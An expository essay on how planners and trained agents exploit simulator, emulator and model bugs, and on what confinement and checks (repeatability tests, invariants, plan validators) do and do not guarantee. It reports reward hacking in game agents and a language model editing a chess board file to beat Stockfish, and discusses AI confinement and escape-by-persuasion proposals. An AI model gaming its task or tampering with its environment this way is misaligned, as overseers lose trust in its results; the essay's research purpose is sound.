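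Evolved programs won many games by placing a piece very far from the others right at the start. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. If an opponent used one byte for every square between the pieces, a move 100,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically would require about 10 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer of the time had.

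The distant move is legal on an infinite board but useless, because a lone piece out there cannot contribute to a line near the centre. Under the specified rules, it would have given the opponent a free turn. The exploit relied on how the opponents stored the board and how the tournament program treated a crash, neither of which the rules mention. Memory-saving storage would have protected an opponent that used it. The organisers could have stopped the trick for everyone by limiting the coordinates or declaring a match void when a program ran out of memory.

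### Searching with an emulator

A program that controls an emulator can use it as a model for planning by saving the entire memory, trying some inputs, then restoring the saved copy and trying others.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes software that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). One program works out from a recording of human play what counts as progress, and another, playfun, searches for button presses that produce as much progress as possible. The controller's eight buttons allow 256 combinations per frame, and the console runs at about 60 frames a second, so one second of play has 256^60, or about 3 × 10^144, possible input sequences. Playfun can try only a tiny sample of them.

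The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games tend to store values such as the score or the number of lives in fixed locations. Murphy's program looks for lists of memory locations whose values generally rise during the recording. It compares two memories by the first location in the list and, if those values are equal, by the next. With the list (world, level), moving from level 1-4 to level 2-1 counts as progress even though the level number has fallen. The program scores a new memory from 0 to 1 by where it ranks among all the values in the recording. A memory that ranks above all of them gets a 1.

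This score does not account for whether play is legal. A famous glitch in Super Mario Bros. leads to a "Minus World", which the screen labels as world −1. Murphy explains that the memory actually contains world 36, a number left there by chance, and that the game reads garbage data as a description of the level. This corrupted state would receive the maximum value of 1 for the list (world, level), so a search that reached it would favor it. Murphy mentions the Minus World to explain the odd label, not as something that playfun reached.

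Murphy gives bug exploitation as an example of the novel play his method can produce. However, playfun's most famous trick was to pause Tetris just before losing and leave the game paused. This required no bug, since pausing is legal, and was instead another fault in the objective.

The scoring code also had a bug, which Murphy noticed while writing the paper. It gave too much weight to lists whose values were high at the beginning of the recording. He had spent a long time tuning the search without checking this code, and fixing it greatly improved the results. Tests of a planner should therefore check the code that computes the score as carefully as the code that computes the next state.

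The emulator also adds regularities that the console lacks. Murphy notes that a real NES starts with memory that holds unpredictable values or whatever the last game left there, while emulators tend to fill it with a fixed pattern. A plan that worked only with this pattern would rely on the emulator, even if the emulator ran every instruction correctly.

The Brute, a search method for Atari games, depends almost entirely on games being exactly repeatable. Its developers used the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used wrapper around the Stella emulator that originally started every game in the same state and added no randomness. The Brute plays a game repeatedly, records in a tree which action sequences scored well, and tries variations on them. It needs no saved states, because repeating the same actions from the start always leads to the same position. The result is an open-loop plan,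 a fixed list of actions that the program plays without looking at the screen.

On a deterministic emulator, a list of actions that scores 10,000 points once will score 10,000 every time, whether or not it shows any skill. Whether this is an exploit depends on the specified model. If the task is to find inputs that score highly on one exact machine, the Brute has solved it. But researchers mostly used the Atari games to measure whether an agent could respond to what it saw, and for that purpose the perfect repeatability was an artifact. They later introduced sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, to remove it.

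Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues presented in 2019, uses saved states more directly. They developed it for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must cross many dangerous rooms and rarely scores. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the emulator to that state, tries random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. An agent that started from the beginning each time would usually die before it returned to the edge of the explored area. In its basic form, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, several times the previous best.

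Restoring a saved state is a documented function of the emulator, not a bug, but it gives the search an ability that no player at a console has. To address this, Ecoffet and colleagues added another phase that trained a policy to reproduce the best trajectories in games with some randomness and no restoring. A later version could also return to earlier situations by playing until it reached them. The search phase is close to planning, but the final product is a trained policy.

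Montezuma's Revenge also has an ordinary scoring glitch. A player in mckafka99's thread mentions that the treasure room lets people run the score up to its maximum. A search that reaches this room could benefit from the port's bug as well as from the saved states, and no one could tell from the score alone which had produced the points.

### Minecraft, NetHack and chess

Dharna and colleagues describe game exploits from experiments before 2025, two of which involve agents that started out with knowledge from people. In one, from 2022, OpenAI researchers trained a policy to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft and then improved it with reinforcement learning. A Minecraft player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment can make the item appear in the inventory without crafting it. This phantom item is useless, but the wrapper around the game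 counted it and gave the reward. The policy learned to collect rewards for a crafting table this way, and without a real table it could not make even a wooden pickaxe. Both the game's false display and the wrapper's reliance on it contributed to the exploit.

Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to play NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987, using a reward built from a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The policy succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than any earlier method, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters change their appearance at random, and eventually one next to the player looked like the Oracle. The success test checked only what the screen showed, so this counted as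 reaching the Oracle. The researchers discovered the trick when they examined the recorded games, and suspected that earlier algorithms had missed it because they explored less well.

In a 2025 example, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, told several language models to win against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and let them type commands on the computer that ran the game. In some attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview replaced the file that stored the position with one in which it was winning. The model did not need a bug in the chess engine, because the setup let a player edit the board. A conventional chess planner could not have done this, because its actions are limited to chess moves.

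The table lists the cases by the layer where the fault occurred. In most of the unplanned cases, the score seemed fine, and people noticed the fault by looking at what the agent did.

| Case | Type of system | Could it search the simulator when choosing actions? | Layer of the fault | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert, blinking pyramid | Policy from an evolution strategy | No | Probably the port; emulator or timing may have helped | Researchers watched the games |
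| Q\*bert, luring Coily | Policy from an evolution strategy | No | Port, if the game fails to deduct a life; otherwise the objective | Researchers watched the games |
| NERO, walking up walls | Evolved robots | No | Game engine | Visible during development |
| Doom, vanishing fireballs | Evolved policy | No | Neural network in place of game and emulator | Researchers observed the controller's play |
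| StarCraft II, handover | Policies from reinforcement learning | No | Wrapper | Researchers watched the battles |
| Tic-tac-toe, distant moves | Evolved neural network | No | Opponents' programs and the rule for crashes | Someone traced the unexpected wins to crashes |
| Minecraft, phantom items | Policy from imitation and reinforcement learning | No | Game display and wrapper | The agent failed to make a pickaxe |
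| NetHack, false Oracle | Policy from reinforcement learning | No | Wrapper's test for success | Researchers examined the recorded games |
| Chess, edited board | Language-model agent | Could run commands on the computer | Wrapper, which left the board file open to changes | Researchers read the logs |
| playfun | Planner | Yes, with saved states | Game bugs; the objective in Tetris | Murphy watched the results |
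| The Brute | Open-loop search | Yes, by replaying from the start | Emulator and wrapper: no randomness | Known from the start |
| Go-Explore | Search, then a trained policy | Yes, in the search phase | None required; it relies on saved states | Known from the start |

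## Whether exploiting a bug breaks confinement

The seekers that surfed on boxes broke the intended rules of hide-and-seek, but nobody reported any effect on the computers that ran the game. One can say they stayed inside their model, because it contained everything they exploited, or that they escaped it, because the designers never meant boxes to move that way.

The choice matters because some safety arguments depend on it. According to these arguments, a planner that reasons only within a supplied model will not make plans about the rest of the world. For instance, the delivery robot's planner will never plan to bribe a mechanic, because its model contains no mechanics or money.

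### Who makes the claim

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing AI inside simulated worlds that receive no input from outside. The main concern was information leaking in. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, explains that people could watch such a simulation as long as the AI could not discern their reactions, from which it might learn how to talk them into releasing it. *Simpler cruder virtual world AIs* describes a weaker scheme, in which the AI earns reward only for events before a fixed time. People switch it off at that time, then read its output. They may not look earlier, because the AI would then have a reason to influence whether they step in.

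*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a system that would learn a model of the outside world from data such as the contents of the internet, but the model would have no concept of "me". The system's safety would depend on its ignorance about itself.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) relies on the claim less than one might expect. The systems it proposes have a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's outputs, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. The paper does not require the AI to be built or confined in a particular way, so an AI that knew a great deal about the outside world could still qualify.

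Dalrymple and colleagues come closer to the claim when they discuss an AI agent that would help write the proofs. It would interact only with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and could only add to a library of formal facts. Because it would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, they expect it to know little about the outside world, which would limit its potential to seek power. But computer science includes operating systems and their security flaws, so the agent might still know a good deal about the computer it runs on.

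A planner in the strict sense is more plausibly ignorant, since it has not been trained on any text. It can use only what comes from its search procedure, its random numbers or the simulator's responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two characters to illustrate what this account omits. Alexei is separate from his environment and can treat it as a function, choosing whichever input gives the most reward. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and her choices are part of it. A planner resembles Alexei in that it is an algorithm that calls T_code, but the computer running it is physically part of the world, like Emmy. The safety claim assumes that this makes no difference.

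### Confinement in computer security

"Confinement" had a narrower meaning in computer security decades earlier. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data. Confining the program means ensuring that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller".

Lampson wrote that even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the program can still harm the customer by leaking the data or by failing to perform as advertised. He counted only leaking as a confinement problem. He saw no general technical solution for wrong results short of certifying the program, but wrong results, unlike most leaks, leave evidence.

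An exploit does not by itself break confinement as Lampson defines it. A simulator that lets a robot drive on an empty tank does not perform as advertised, but it leaks no data. Lampson's remark about evidence is too optimistic for planners, though, because a false delivery looks like an excellent result until someone checks the plan against the rules or the real robot stops.

Lampson also stressed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. The same simulator can be confined on one computer and unconfined on another, so nobody can show that it is confined in his sense by reading its code alone.

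### The case for confinement to the code

Confinement to the code requires the planner's choices to depend only on the implemented model. Write the planner as a function

plan = S(T_code, R, s_0, r)

where S is the search procedure, R the score, s_0 the start state and r the random seed. If someone changes the rulebook, the weather or the owner's bank balance but leaves these inputs alone, the plan must stay the same.

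On this view, an exploit is reassuring because it suggests that the planner used only its simulator. The delivery planner tried every sequence of up to nine actions, so it could not have overlooked the four moves to the right, which scored higher than the nine-action detour. If it had returned the detour anyway, it would have had to learn from somewhere else that robots need fuel. Its owner would then have had reason to worry, because that source might contain other facts about the world.

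Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about learning algorithms. A loophole is a good sign to a researcher testing how well an algorithm achieves a given objective, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve it. The same loophole is a problem for someone who wants Lego blocks stacked.

An exploit is only weak evidence of confinement, however. A planner with outside information could return the same four moves if it used that information to raise its score rather than to obey the rules. The exploit rules out only a planner that uses outside information to avoid bugs.

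Time limits can also break confinement to the code. Many planners stop after a fixed number of seconds, so on a faster computer they try more plans and may return a different one. The chosen plan then depends on the host computer, even if the simulator has no access to it. Stopping after a fixed number of simulator calls removes this dependence.

### The case for confinement to the specification

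Confinement to the specification requires that the planner's chosen plans are also valid, with the same result, in the specified model. For a plan a_1, …, a_n with simulated states s_0, …, s_n, it is enough that both models use the same score and that

T_code(s_(t−1), a_t) = T_spec(s_(t−1), a_t) for t = 1, …, n.

Both models start in s_0, so if they agree on every step of the returned plan, they reach the same states from start to finish. This condition doesn't cover plans that the planner rejected. A bug may have hidden a better plan among them, but the returned plan still works as predicted.

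The argument for this requirement is that people often prove things about the rules, not about the code. Suppose an attendant at the pump checks the robot's brakes, and the designer wants to show that no robot gets past cell 4 without a check. The sum x + f starts at 2 + 2 = 4. Until the first refill, a move to the right adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from f, a move to the left lowers both, and a refused move changes neither, so no move increases the sum. Since f cannot be negative, no plan of any length can take the robot past cell 4 before it visits the pump.

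In the code, the exploit takes the robot from (4, 0) to (5, 255), whose sum is 260, although the robot has never been near the pump. How much this matters depends on where the plan runs. On a real road that follows the rules, the robot stops at cell 4 and the theorem about the brakes remains true. But the planner's prediction is wrong, and the owner gets a stranded robot instead of the expected delivery. If the plan runs in the simulator itself, as it would in a game, a robot with unchecked brakes reaches cell 5, and the theorem is false there.

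Dalrymple and colleagues set a similar standard for their most ambitious world models, which would be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. In a sound abstraction, every step the detailed system can take has a counterpart in the simpler model. The robot's rules are not a sound abstraction of its code, because the code allows a step from (4, 0) to (5, 255) that the rules do not.

They also recommend that a world model allow for more outcomes than can really occur, where feasible. This makes verification more conservative, since the verifier has to show that all of those outcomes are acceptable. But the extra outcomes can mislead a planner. If a model allows a move on an empty tank to end at either cell 4 or cell 5, a planner that assumes the best outcome will drive on, while one that prepares for the worst will refuel.

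Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for models with errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an agent that provably meets the safety specification in the model should meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this is about 90%. However, ε must bound the error probability on the steps the agent actually takes, and a planner that exploits errors may encounter them far more often than a tester who samples random plans.

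In practice, someone has to know what the rules are to judge whether a planner has broken them. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on a spectrum with Move 37, a surprising and pivotal move that AlphaGo played in Go, and say there is no objective way to distinguish such undesirable solutions from desirable ones. Written rules sometimes make the distinction easy, as with Move 37, which was legal in Go, but no written rule covered whether hide-and-seek players may ride on boxes.

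### The case for host isolation

Host isolation requires that running the simulator neither changes the host beyond the simulator's own working memory nor brings in information from the host. The argument for it is that the original worry was about the rest of the world. A simulated robot that drives without fuel doesn't affect roads, banks or other programs, however badly it breaks the simulator's rules. Someone can also test for isolation without knowing those rules.

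Confinement is especially important for planners because a planner runs the simulator for every plan it considers, including those it rejects. If each run writes to a shared file, a search through ten million plans writes to the file ten million times. Checking the final plan before anyone carries it out is too late to prevent those writes.

Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect its own task specification. They write that this is true in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world, where the reward function is stored on a computer that an agent might reach. The simulator also runs on a computer, so it is sandboxed only if the agent is isolated from the host.

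It is less clear which layers of software and hardware the isolation must cover. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains an earlier plan by Dalrymple, asked whether a formal world model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw, and whether the software and hardware would also need formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. As one approach, they discuss building larger systems from simple components that have physics-based proofs. Most people who run a simulator have to trust their processor and operating system instead.

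Isolating the simulation from the host machine protects the outside world only while the planner is searching. If people then carry out a plan that relies on a simulator bug, the plan can strand a real robot even though the simulation never accessed the host.

### Boxes, battles and a radio

Box surfing meets two of the three requirements. The seekers were trained policies, but a planner that found the same trick in the same code would be confined to the code, and no one has reported any effect on the host. It would fail the third requirement by violating the specification, provided that the designers meant agents to need the ground to push against.

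The StarCraft handover is harder to judge. Units left the policies' control, and the game's built-in player won the battles. This violated the specification, because the researchers wanted the policies to do the fighting. Whether the policies stayed within the code depends on what the model includes. If the model is the whole game plus the wrapper, it includes the built-in player. But if someone had vouched only for the battle area, the wins came from a program that nobody had examined. Lampson's rule for a similar situation was that when a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. Anyone who vouches for a planner should therefore list the programs inside the boundary before asking whether anything crossed it.

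In these cases, no information came from outside the computer. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment with electronic circuits in which outside information did get in. An evolutionary algorithm designed circuits that were supposed to oscillate 25,000 times a second. Each could use ten transistors, joined through a board of programmable switches, but no capacitors, which usually provide the timing. The algorithm tested the circuits in hardware, not in simulation. It set the switches, measured the output 20 times over two milliseconds, and rewarded a strong signal with a steady frequency near the target.

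Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. These circuits were using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The waves apparently stayed steady enough for the two milliseconds of each measurement.

Circuits also came to depend on other things in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. Another kept oscillating until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After the computer set the switches again, this circuit worked with the iron on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that it needed some initial condition, such as a leftover electric charge.

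This search used the physical laboratory in place of a simulator, so confinement to the code does not apply. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced such a sensor, because its programmer must specify in advance every way the environment can affect an agent. If the simulator has no radio waves, for example, a search cannot find a sensor that detects them.

But a programmer can create an input by accident. Code may read the computer's clock, a file that other programs can change, or uninitialised memory, which still holds data from an earlier program or calculation. This leftover data is like the leftover charge, and a program that works only with a debugging tool attached is like the circuit that worked only with an oscilloscope connected. Flaws in games and emulators have also sometimes let content running inside them affect the host computer, so a simulator's bugs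 may have effects outside it.

### When the model contains the host

Accidental inputs are the strongest objection to relying on confinement to the code. If the simulator reads from the host or writes to it, its real form is

T_code(s, a, h) = (s′, h′)

where h is the part of the host's condition that the code reads or changes. A planner can then depend only on the implemented model and still depend on the host, because the model includes h.

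Suppose the delivery simulator adds a five-point penalty for driving on a busy road, and treats the road as busy whenever the computer's clock shows an even second. Suppose also that *fill* does nothing away from the pump but takes the computer a long time to process. Using *fill* there can then delay the next move until an odd second. This adds a one-point penalty but avoids the five-point one, so the search favours it. The planner has selected an action for its effect on the computer's timing, although nothing in its program represents a computer.

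The safety claim for confinement to the code was that the planner would not make plans about the rest of the world, but part of that world is now in the model. This is a problem even though the simulator is at fault and the planner used only what it was given. The problem is worse if the simulator both reads and writes a shared file, because the search can then try out changes to the file and keep the ones that raise the score.

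Confinement to the code therefore supports the safety claim only if the host is also isolated. The simulator's output must depend only on the state, the action and the seed, and the run must leave h unchanged.

### Checking for repeatability and side effects

The check for this is simple to state. Identical state, action and seed must give identical output on different machines and at different times, and nothing outside the simulator's memory may change. Part of it follows from Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. In practice, a tester can proceed as follows:

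1. Save a large number of complete states, including hidden counters and the state of the random number generator. Take some from random play and some from the planner's highest-scoring plans.
2. Run each combination of state, action and seed in a freshly started simulator on at least two computers. Give the computers different dates, file paths and background programs, and compare the resulting states and scores exactly.
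3. Run the same combinations in shuffled order without restarting the simulator. If a result changes, the simulator has probably kept something from an earlier call.
4. Block network access, make all files read-only, and log every attempt to use either. Then allow normal access on a disposable computer and compare its files before and after a run.

Some failures will be due to rounding, since different processors or compilers can produce different last digits. These differences can determine which of two nearly equal plans the planner returns. Using the same compiled program on the same type of processor avoids most of them but makes the test weaker.

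A simulator can pass the check and still have many bugs. The delivery robot's code would pass, because subtracting 1 from an empty tank gives 255 on every machine. The check can also miss a rare dependence on the host, so the sample should include the planner's own best plans.

Runs with identical outputs can also differ in how the computer produced them. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list system load, locks and power consumption as covert channels, which carry information through something not meant for communication. Timing channels carry information through when something happens. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send a message reliably through such a channel even if the effect on the system is tiny.

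An ordinary planner has no cooperating program on the host to decode a message, but timing can still affect its choices. If the planner stops after ten seconds, it compares fewer plans when simulator calls are slow. The tester should therefore repeat the check on the whole planner with a fixed number of simulator calls.

Even then, some channels may remain. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all of them in even a moderately complex system. He suggested limiting how much information covert channels can carry, which is less demanding than blocking every one.

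### Why the checker needs its own process

The check also assumes that the simulator cannot tamper with the program that records the results. Operating systems normally provide this protection by running programs as separate processes, each with its own memory. Code within a single process shares memory, so it lacks this protection.

Lean is a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, and its kernel decides whether a proof is valid. Version 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious metaprogram, which is code that can construct proofs while Lean processes a file, could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one.

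The attack required the metaprogram to run in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes, such a metaprogram, if malicious, already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted, so the bug added no new kind of attack. The bug did not affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs that might be dishonest. Repairing the kernel was necessary, but even a perfect kernel would be vulnerable to hostile code in its own process. The same problem would arise with the theorem-proving agent that Dalrymple and colleagues describe if it could supply code as well as proofs.

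A simulator can cause similar damage by accident. If it runs in the same process as the code that ranks plans, a stray memory write could change a stored score. A write of this kind is suspected of corrupting Q\*bert's bonus timer.

It is safer to run the planner and simulator in one process and the checker in another. The checker receives only the start state, the seed and the list of actions, and calculates the score itself, so a bad write in the simulator cannot alter its result. But if both processes run the same faulty rules, the checker will reproduce the exploit and approve it.

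### Choosing the requirement

Someone who has to vouch for a planner should first write out the safety argument, then choose the requirement whose failure would make one of the argument's steps false. The table applies this rule to three common claims.

| Claim in the safety argument | Requirement | Does an exploit refute the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The planner uses no information beyond what its designers supplied | Confinement to the code, plus host isolation | No |
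| The search does no harm to the computer or network, whatever it finds | Host isolation | Only if the bug affects the host |
| The plan will work as predicted and respect the rules | Confinement to the specification | Yes |

A tester who uses a planner to find bugs in a game needs host isolation and should welcome exploits. A company that runs real robots on the road needs confinement to the specification, because it relies on the predicted deliveries. It also needs evidence that the specified model matches real road conditions, which none of the three requirements provides.

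## Checking a symbolic model before planning

A company that needs its planner to stay within the specification can check the model for errors before any planner uses it. This is easiest with a declarative model, because other programs can read it. The standard language for such models is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), introduced in 1998. Programs that search PDDL models are planners in the strict sense.

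PDDL describes the world through predicates, which are properties and relations, as in "robot r1 holds part p1". A state is the set of facts that are true, and any fact not in the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a domain file declares the predicates and actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the start state and the goal.

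Let Add(a) be the facts that action a makes true and Del(a) the facts it makes false. The next state is then

T_code(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

When applying an action, the planner removes the facts the action deletes and then inserts the ones it adds. All other facts stay as they were. The modeller therefore need not list everything an action does not change, but a fact remains true until some action deletes it.

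### One part in two assemblies

Consider a workshop in which robot r1 works on assembly a1 and robot r2 works on assembly a2. Each assembly needs one part. The modeller writes these two actions:

```
(:action hand-over
  :parameters (?from - robot ?to - robot ?p - part)
  :precondition (holds ?from ?p)
  :effect (holds ?to ?p))

(:action fit
  :parameters (?r - robot ?p - part ?a - assembly)
  :precondition (and (holds ?r ?p) (works-on ?r ?a))
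  :effect (and (not (holds ?r ?p)) (complete ?a)))
```

The names with question marks are variables, which the planner replaces with particular robots, parts and assemblies. The error is in the effect of *hand-over*, which gives the part to the second robot but doesn't make the first robot let go of it. The correct effect would be `(and (not (holds ?from ?p)) (holds ?to ?p))`.

The workshop has only one part, p1, which r1 holds at the start. The goal is to complete both assemblies, which a planner can do in three actions.

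| Action | State in the faulty model | State under the intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| start | r1 holds p1 | r1 holds p1 |
| hand-over r1 r2 p1 | r1 and r2 hold p1 | r2 holds p1 |
| fit r1 p1 a1 | r2 holds p1; a1 complete | not allowed |
| fit r2 p1 a2 | a1 and a2 complete | |

Under the intended rules, no plan of any length reaches the goal. The goal requires the number of true *holds* facts plus the number of complete assemblies to be at least 2, but this sum starts at 1 and never rises. A correct *hand-over* removes one *holds* fact and adds one, and *fit* removes one and completes at most one assembly. The faulty *hand-over* raises the sum to at least 2.

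A planner can also choose the exploit when a legal plan exists. Suppose there is a spare part in a store. Robot r1 could fit p1 while r2 drove to the store, picked up the spare, drove back and fitted it. That takes five actions, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan would still duplicate p1.

### Why a plan validator accepts the plan

A plan validator checks a finished plan against a model. The usual one for PDDL is VAL. According to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), VAL takes a domain, a problem and a list of actions, and checks that each action's preconditions are true when the action is applied and that the final state satisfies the goal. If a precondition fails, VAL identifies the first action where this happens.

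VAL accepts the plan that builds two assemblies from one part because it checks the plan only against the domain file the planner used. According to that file, robot r1 holds p1 when it fits the part, and so does r2. With the corrected file, VAL would reject the plan at the second action.

A validator therefore protects against mistakes in the planner but not in the model. This is still useful because planners are complicated programs and a validator can be much simpler. But VAL accepting a plan is no evidence that the plan obeys the intended rules unless someone has checked the domain file separately.

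### Looking for a broken invariant

An invariant is a property that must be true in every reachable state. The workshop's designer would expect each part to have at most one holder (a fitted part has none). To check this without running a planner, the designer first confirms that the property is true at the start. Then, for each action, the designer assumes the property is true beforehand and works out whether it is still true afterwards.

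*Fit* passes, because it only removes a holder. *Hand-over* fails. Its precondition requires the first robot to hold the part, so by assumption no other robot does. Afterwards both robots hold it, unless they are the same robot. Checking these two actions was enough to find the error, and the result applies to any number of robots and parts.

A true invariant can also fail this check. In the corrected workshop, the number of complete assemblies never exceeds the number of parts. If p1 is the only part, this property is true in a state where a1 is complete and r2 still holds p1, but *fit* then breaks it. That state can never arise, but the check still covers it. Proving a stronger property solves this problem. One such property is the earlier claim that *holds* facts and complete assemblies together never exceed the number of parts.

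This check compares the model against invariants, which have to come from someone who knows the rules. It misses any error that breaks none of the listed invariants. For instance, the workshop model lets a robot hold six parts at once, which doesn't break the one-holder rule because each part still has only one holder. Some planners also derive invariants from the domain file to speed up their search. They could not derive the one-holder rule from the faulty file, because the rule is false there, and a modeller who expected to see it in the derived list might notice that it was missing.

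### Model checking and false alarms

A model checker searches the states that a model can reach for one that violates a given property. If it finds one, it returns the actions that lead there as a counterexample. For the one-holder rule in the workshop, the counterexample would be a single *hand-over*.

Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, point out that many counterexamples are plans no sound planner would produce. They discuss an earlier check of a spacecraft's planning model, in which the goal was to schedule five data-producing activities. The spacecraft's buffer could hold four blocks of data, and two other activities could free space in it. The model checker returned a schedule that ran those two first, while the buffer was still empty, and so had room for only four data-producing activities. A planner looking for five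 would have discarded this schedule. Shrinah and Eder worry that designers will respond to such false alarms by restricting the model until it also rules out useful plans.

Their remedy is to include the goal in the check. Let p be the safety property, g the goal, and F "at some point". Instead of p, the model checker receives

p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

A counterexample to p′ must violate the property and reach the goal. Shrinah and Eder also change the model so that no action is possible once the goal is true, because a planner would stop there.

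This check was tried on a cave-diving problem from a planning competition. A diver carries up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim between neighbouring places and one for each photograph. The safety property is that a diver inside the cave, away from the entrance, always has a full tank within reach. The goal is to photograph the first location and return to the surface.

| What the model checker took into account | Counterexample |
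|---|---|
| Safety property only | The diver swims in with one tank and is stranded |
| Also the photograph | The diver takes two tanks, gets the photograph and is stranded |
| Also the return to the surface | The diver completes the mission, dives again with the last tank and is stranded |
| Also that planning stops at the goal | None, after an exhaustive search |

The result covers one start state and one goal, so a company with twenty possible goals would need twenty checks. It also depends on a translation from PDDL into the model checker's language, and Shrinah and Eder did not verify that translation. Finally, it assumes a planner that never includes unnecessary actions. A planner that let the diver swim around needlessly could still return a plan with a violation.

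Shrinah and Eder's formula does not entirely remove such detours either. Suppose the workshop's goal is only to complete a1. The sequence "hand over p1, fit it with r1" violates the one-holder rule and reaches the goal, so the model checker would return it as a counterexample. But it is not a valid counterexample by their own definition, because *fit* alone reaches the goal.

In this case the supposed false alarm is useful because it exposes a real error in the model. A correct model of cave diving has to allow a diver to drown, so the question is whether a planner would choose a plan in which that happens. But a workshop model is wrong if it ever allows a part to be in two hands, whatever anyone is trying to build. For physical rules like this one, it makes more sense to leave the goal out and treat every counterexample as an error.

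### Comparing the model with another model

*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) describes a tool that checks whether two PDDL domains are functionally equivalent, meaning that the same problems are solvable in both for any set of objects, even if their predicates have different names. More precisely, each domain has a set of state pairs (s, s′) such that some legal sequence of actions leads from s to s′. The domains are equivalent if some one-to-one renaming of the predicates makes these sets identical.

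D-VAL first uses a planner to find and remove redundant actions, such as one that merely combines two others. It then expresses the search for a renaming as logical constraints and passes them to a solver. In one test, it compared a transport domain with a copy in which cargo was renamed "pain", vehicles "pleasure" and loading "overcome". After the researchers made small adjustments to both files, D-VAL matched the renamed terms to the originals. The full benchmark had 75 comparisons based on 13 competition domains, and D-VAL took less than 43 seconds for every domain it examined.

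The faulty and corrected workshops are not equivalent by this definition, because only in the faulty one can actions lead from "r1 holds p1" to "r1 and r2 hold p1". D-VAL could therefore expose the error if the modeller already had the corrected version, but then they would normally just use that version. The tool is more helpful when someone has rewritten a trusted model to make planning faster, or when a program has learned a model from examples and there is a hand-written one to compare it with.

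D-VAL is guaranteed to give a definite answer only for domains in which no two actions have the same kind of effect. For other domains, it can sometimes prove equivalence but can never disprove it. Four of the 13 competition domains had this problem. One of them has separate actions for moving a lift up and down, and both change only the lift's floor.

Functionally equivalent models can also produce plans of different lengths. Suppose a new version of a delivery model has an extra action that takes a robot across two stretches of road in one step. The robot can reach the same places as before, so Shrinah and colleagues would call the two models equivalent. But if each action lowers the score by one point, the planner will predict scores that the real robot cannot achieve. Functional equivalence therefore does not guarantee confinement to the specification, which requires the same result.

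### Bugs in the validators

VAL is a large C++ program and has had bugs of its own. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) defined the meaning of a large part of PDDL in Isabelle/HOL, a system for writing machine-checked proofs. They also wrote an efficient validator and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the plan is valid under their definition. Their definition of a valid plan takes about 50 lines, while the corresponding code takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL, another validator.

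The short definition also covers details that are easy to overlook, such as the order in which an action's effects apply. Suppose the corrected *hand-over* passes part p1 from robot r1 to r1 itself. The effect deletes "r1 holds p1" and also adds it. Abdulaziz and Lammich's definition applies deletions before additions, so r1 keeps the part. In the opposite order, no robot would hold it.

Abdulaziz and Lammich compared their plan validator with older ones and found that VAL could accept one fact in place of another. For a predicate P and objects OA, OB, O and AOB, VAL accepted the fact (P O AOB) as satisfying the precondition (P OA OB), presumably because the object names in both run together as "OAOB". They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also crashed on 111 competition problems and sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action without preconditions.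 INVAL, another older validator, could run forever if the object types in a domain formed a cycle.

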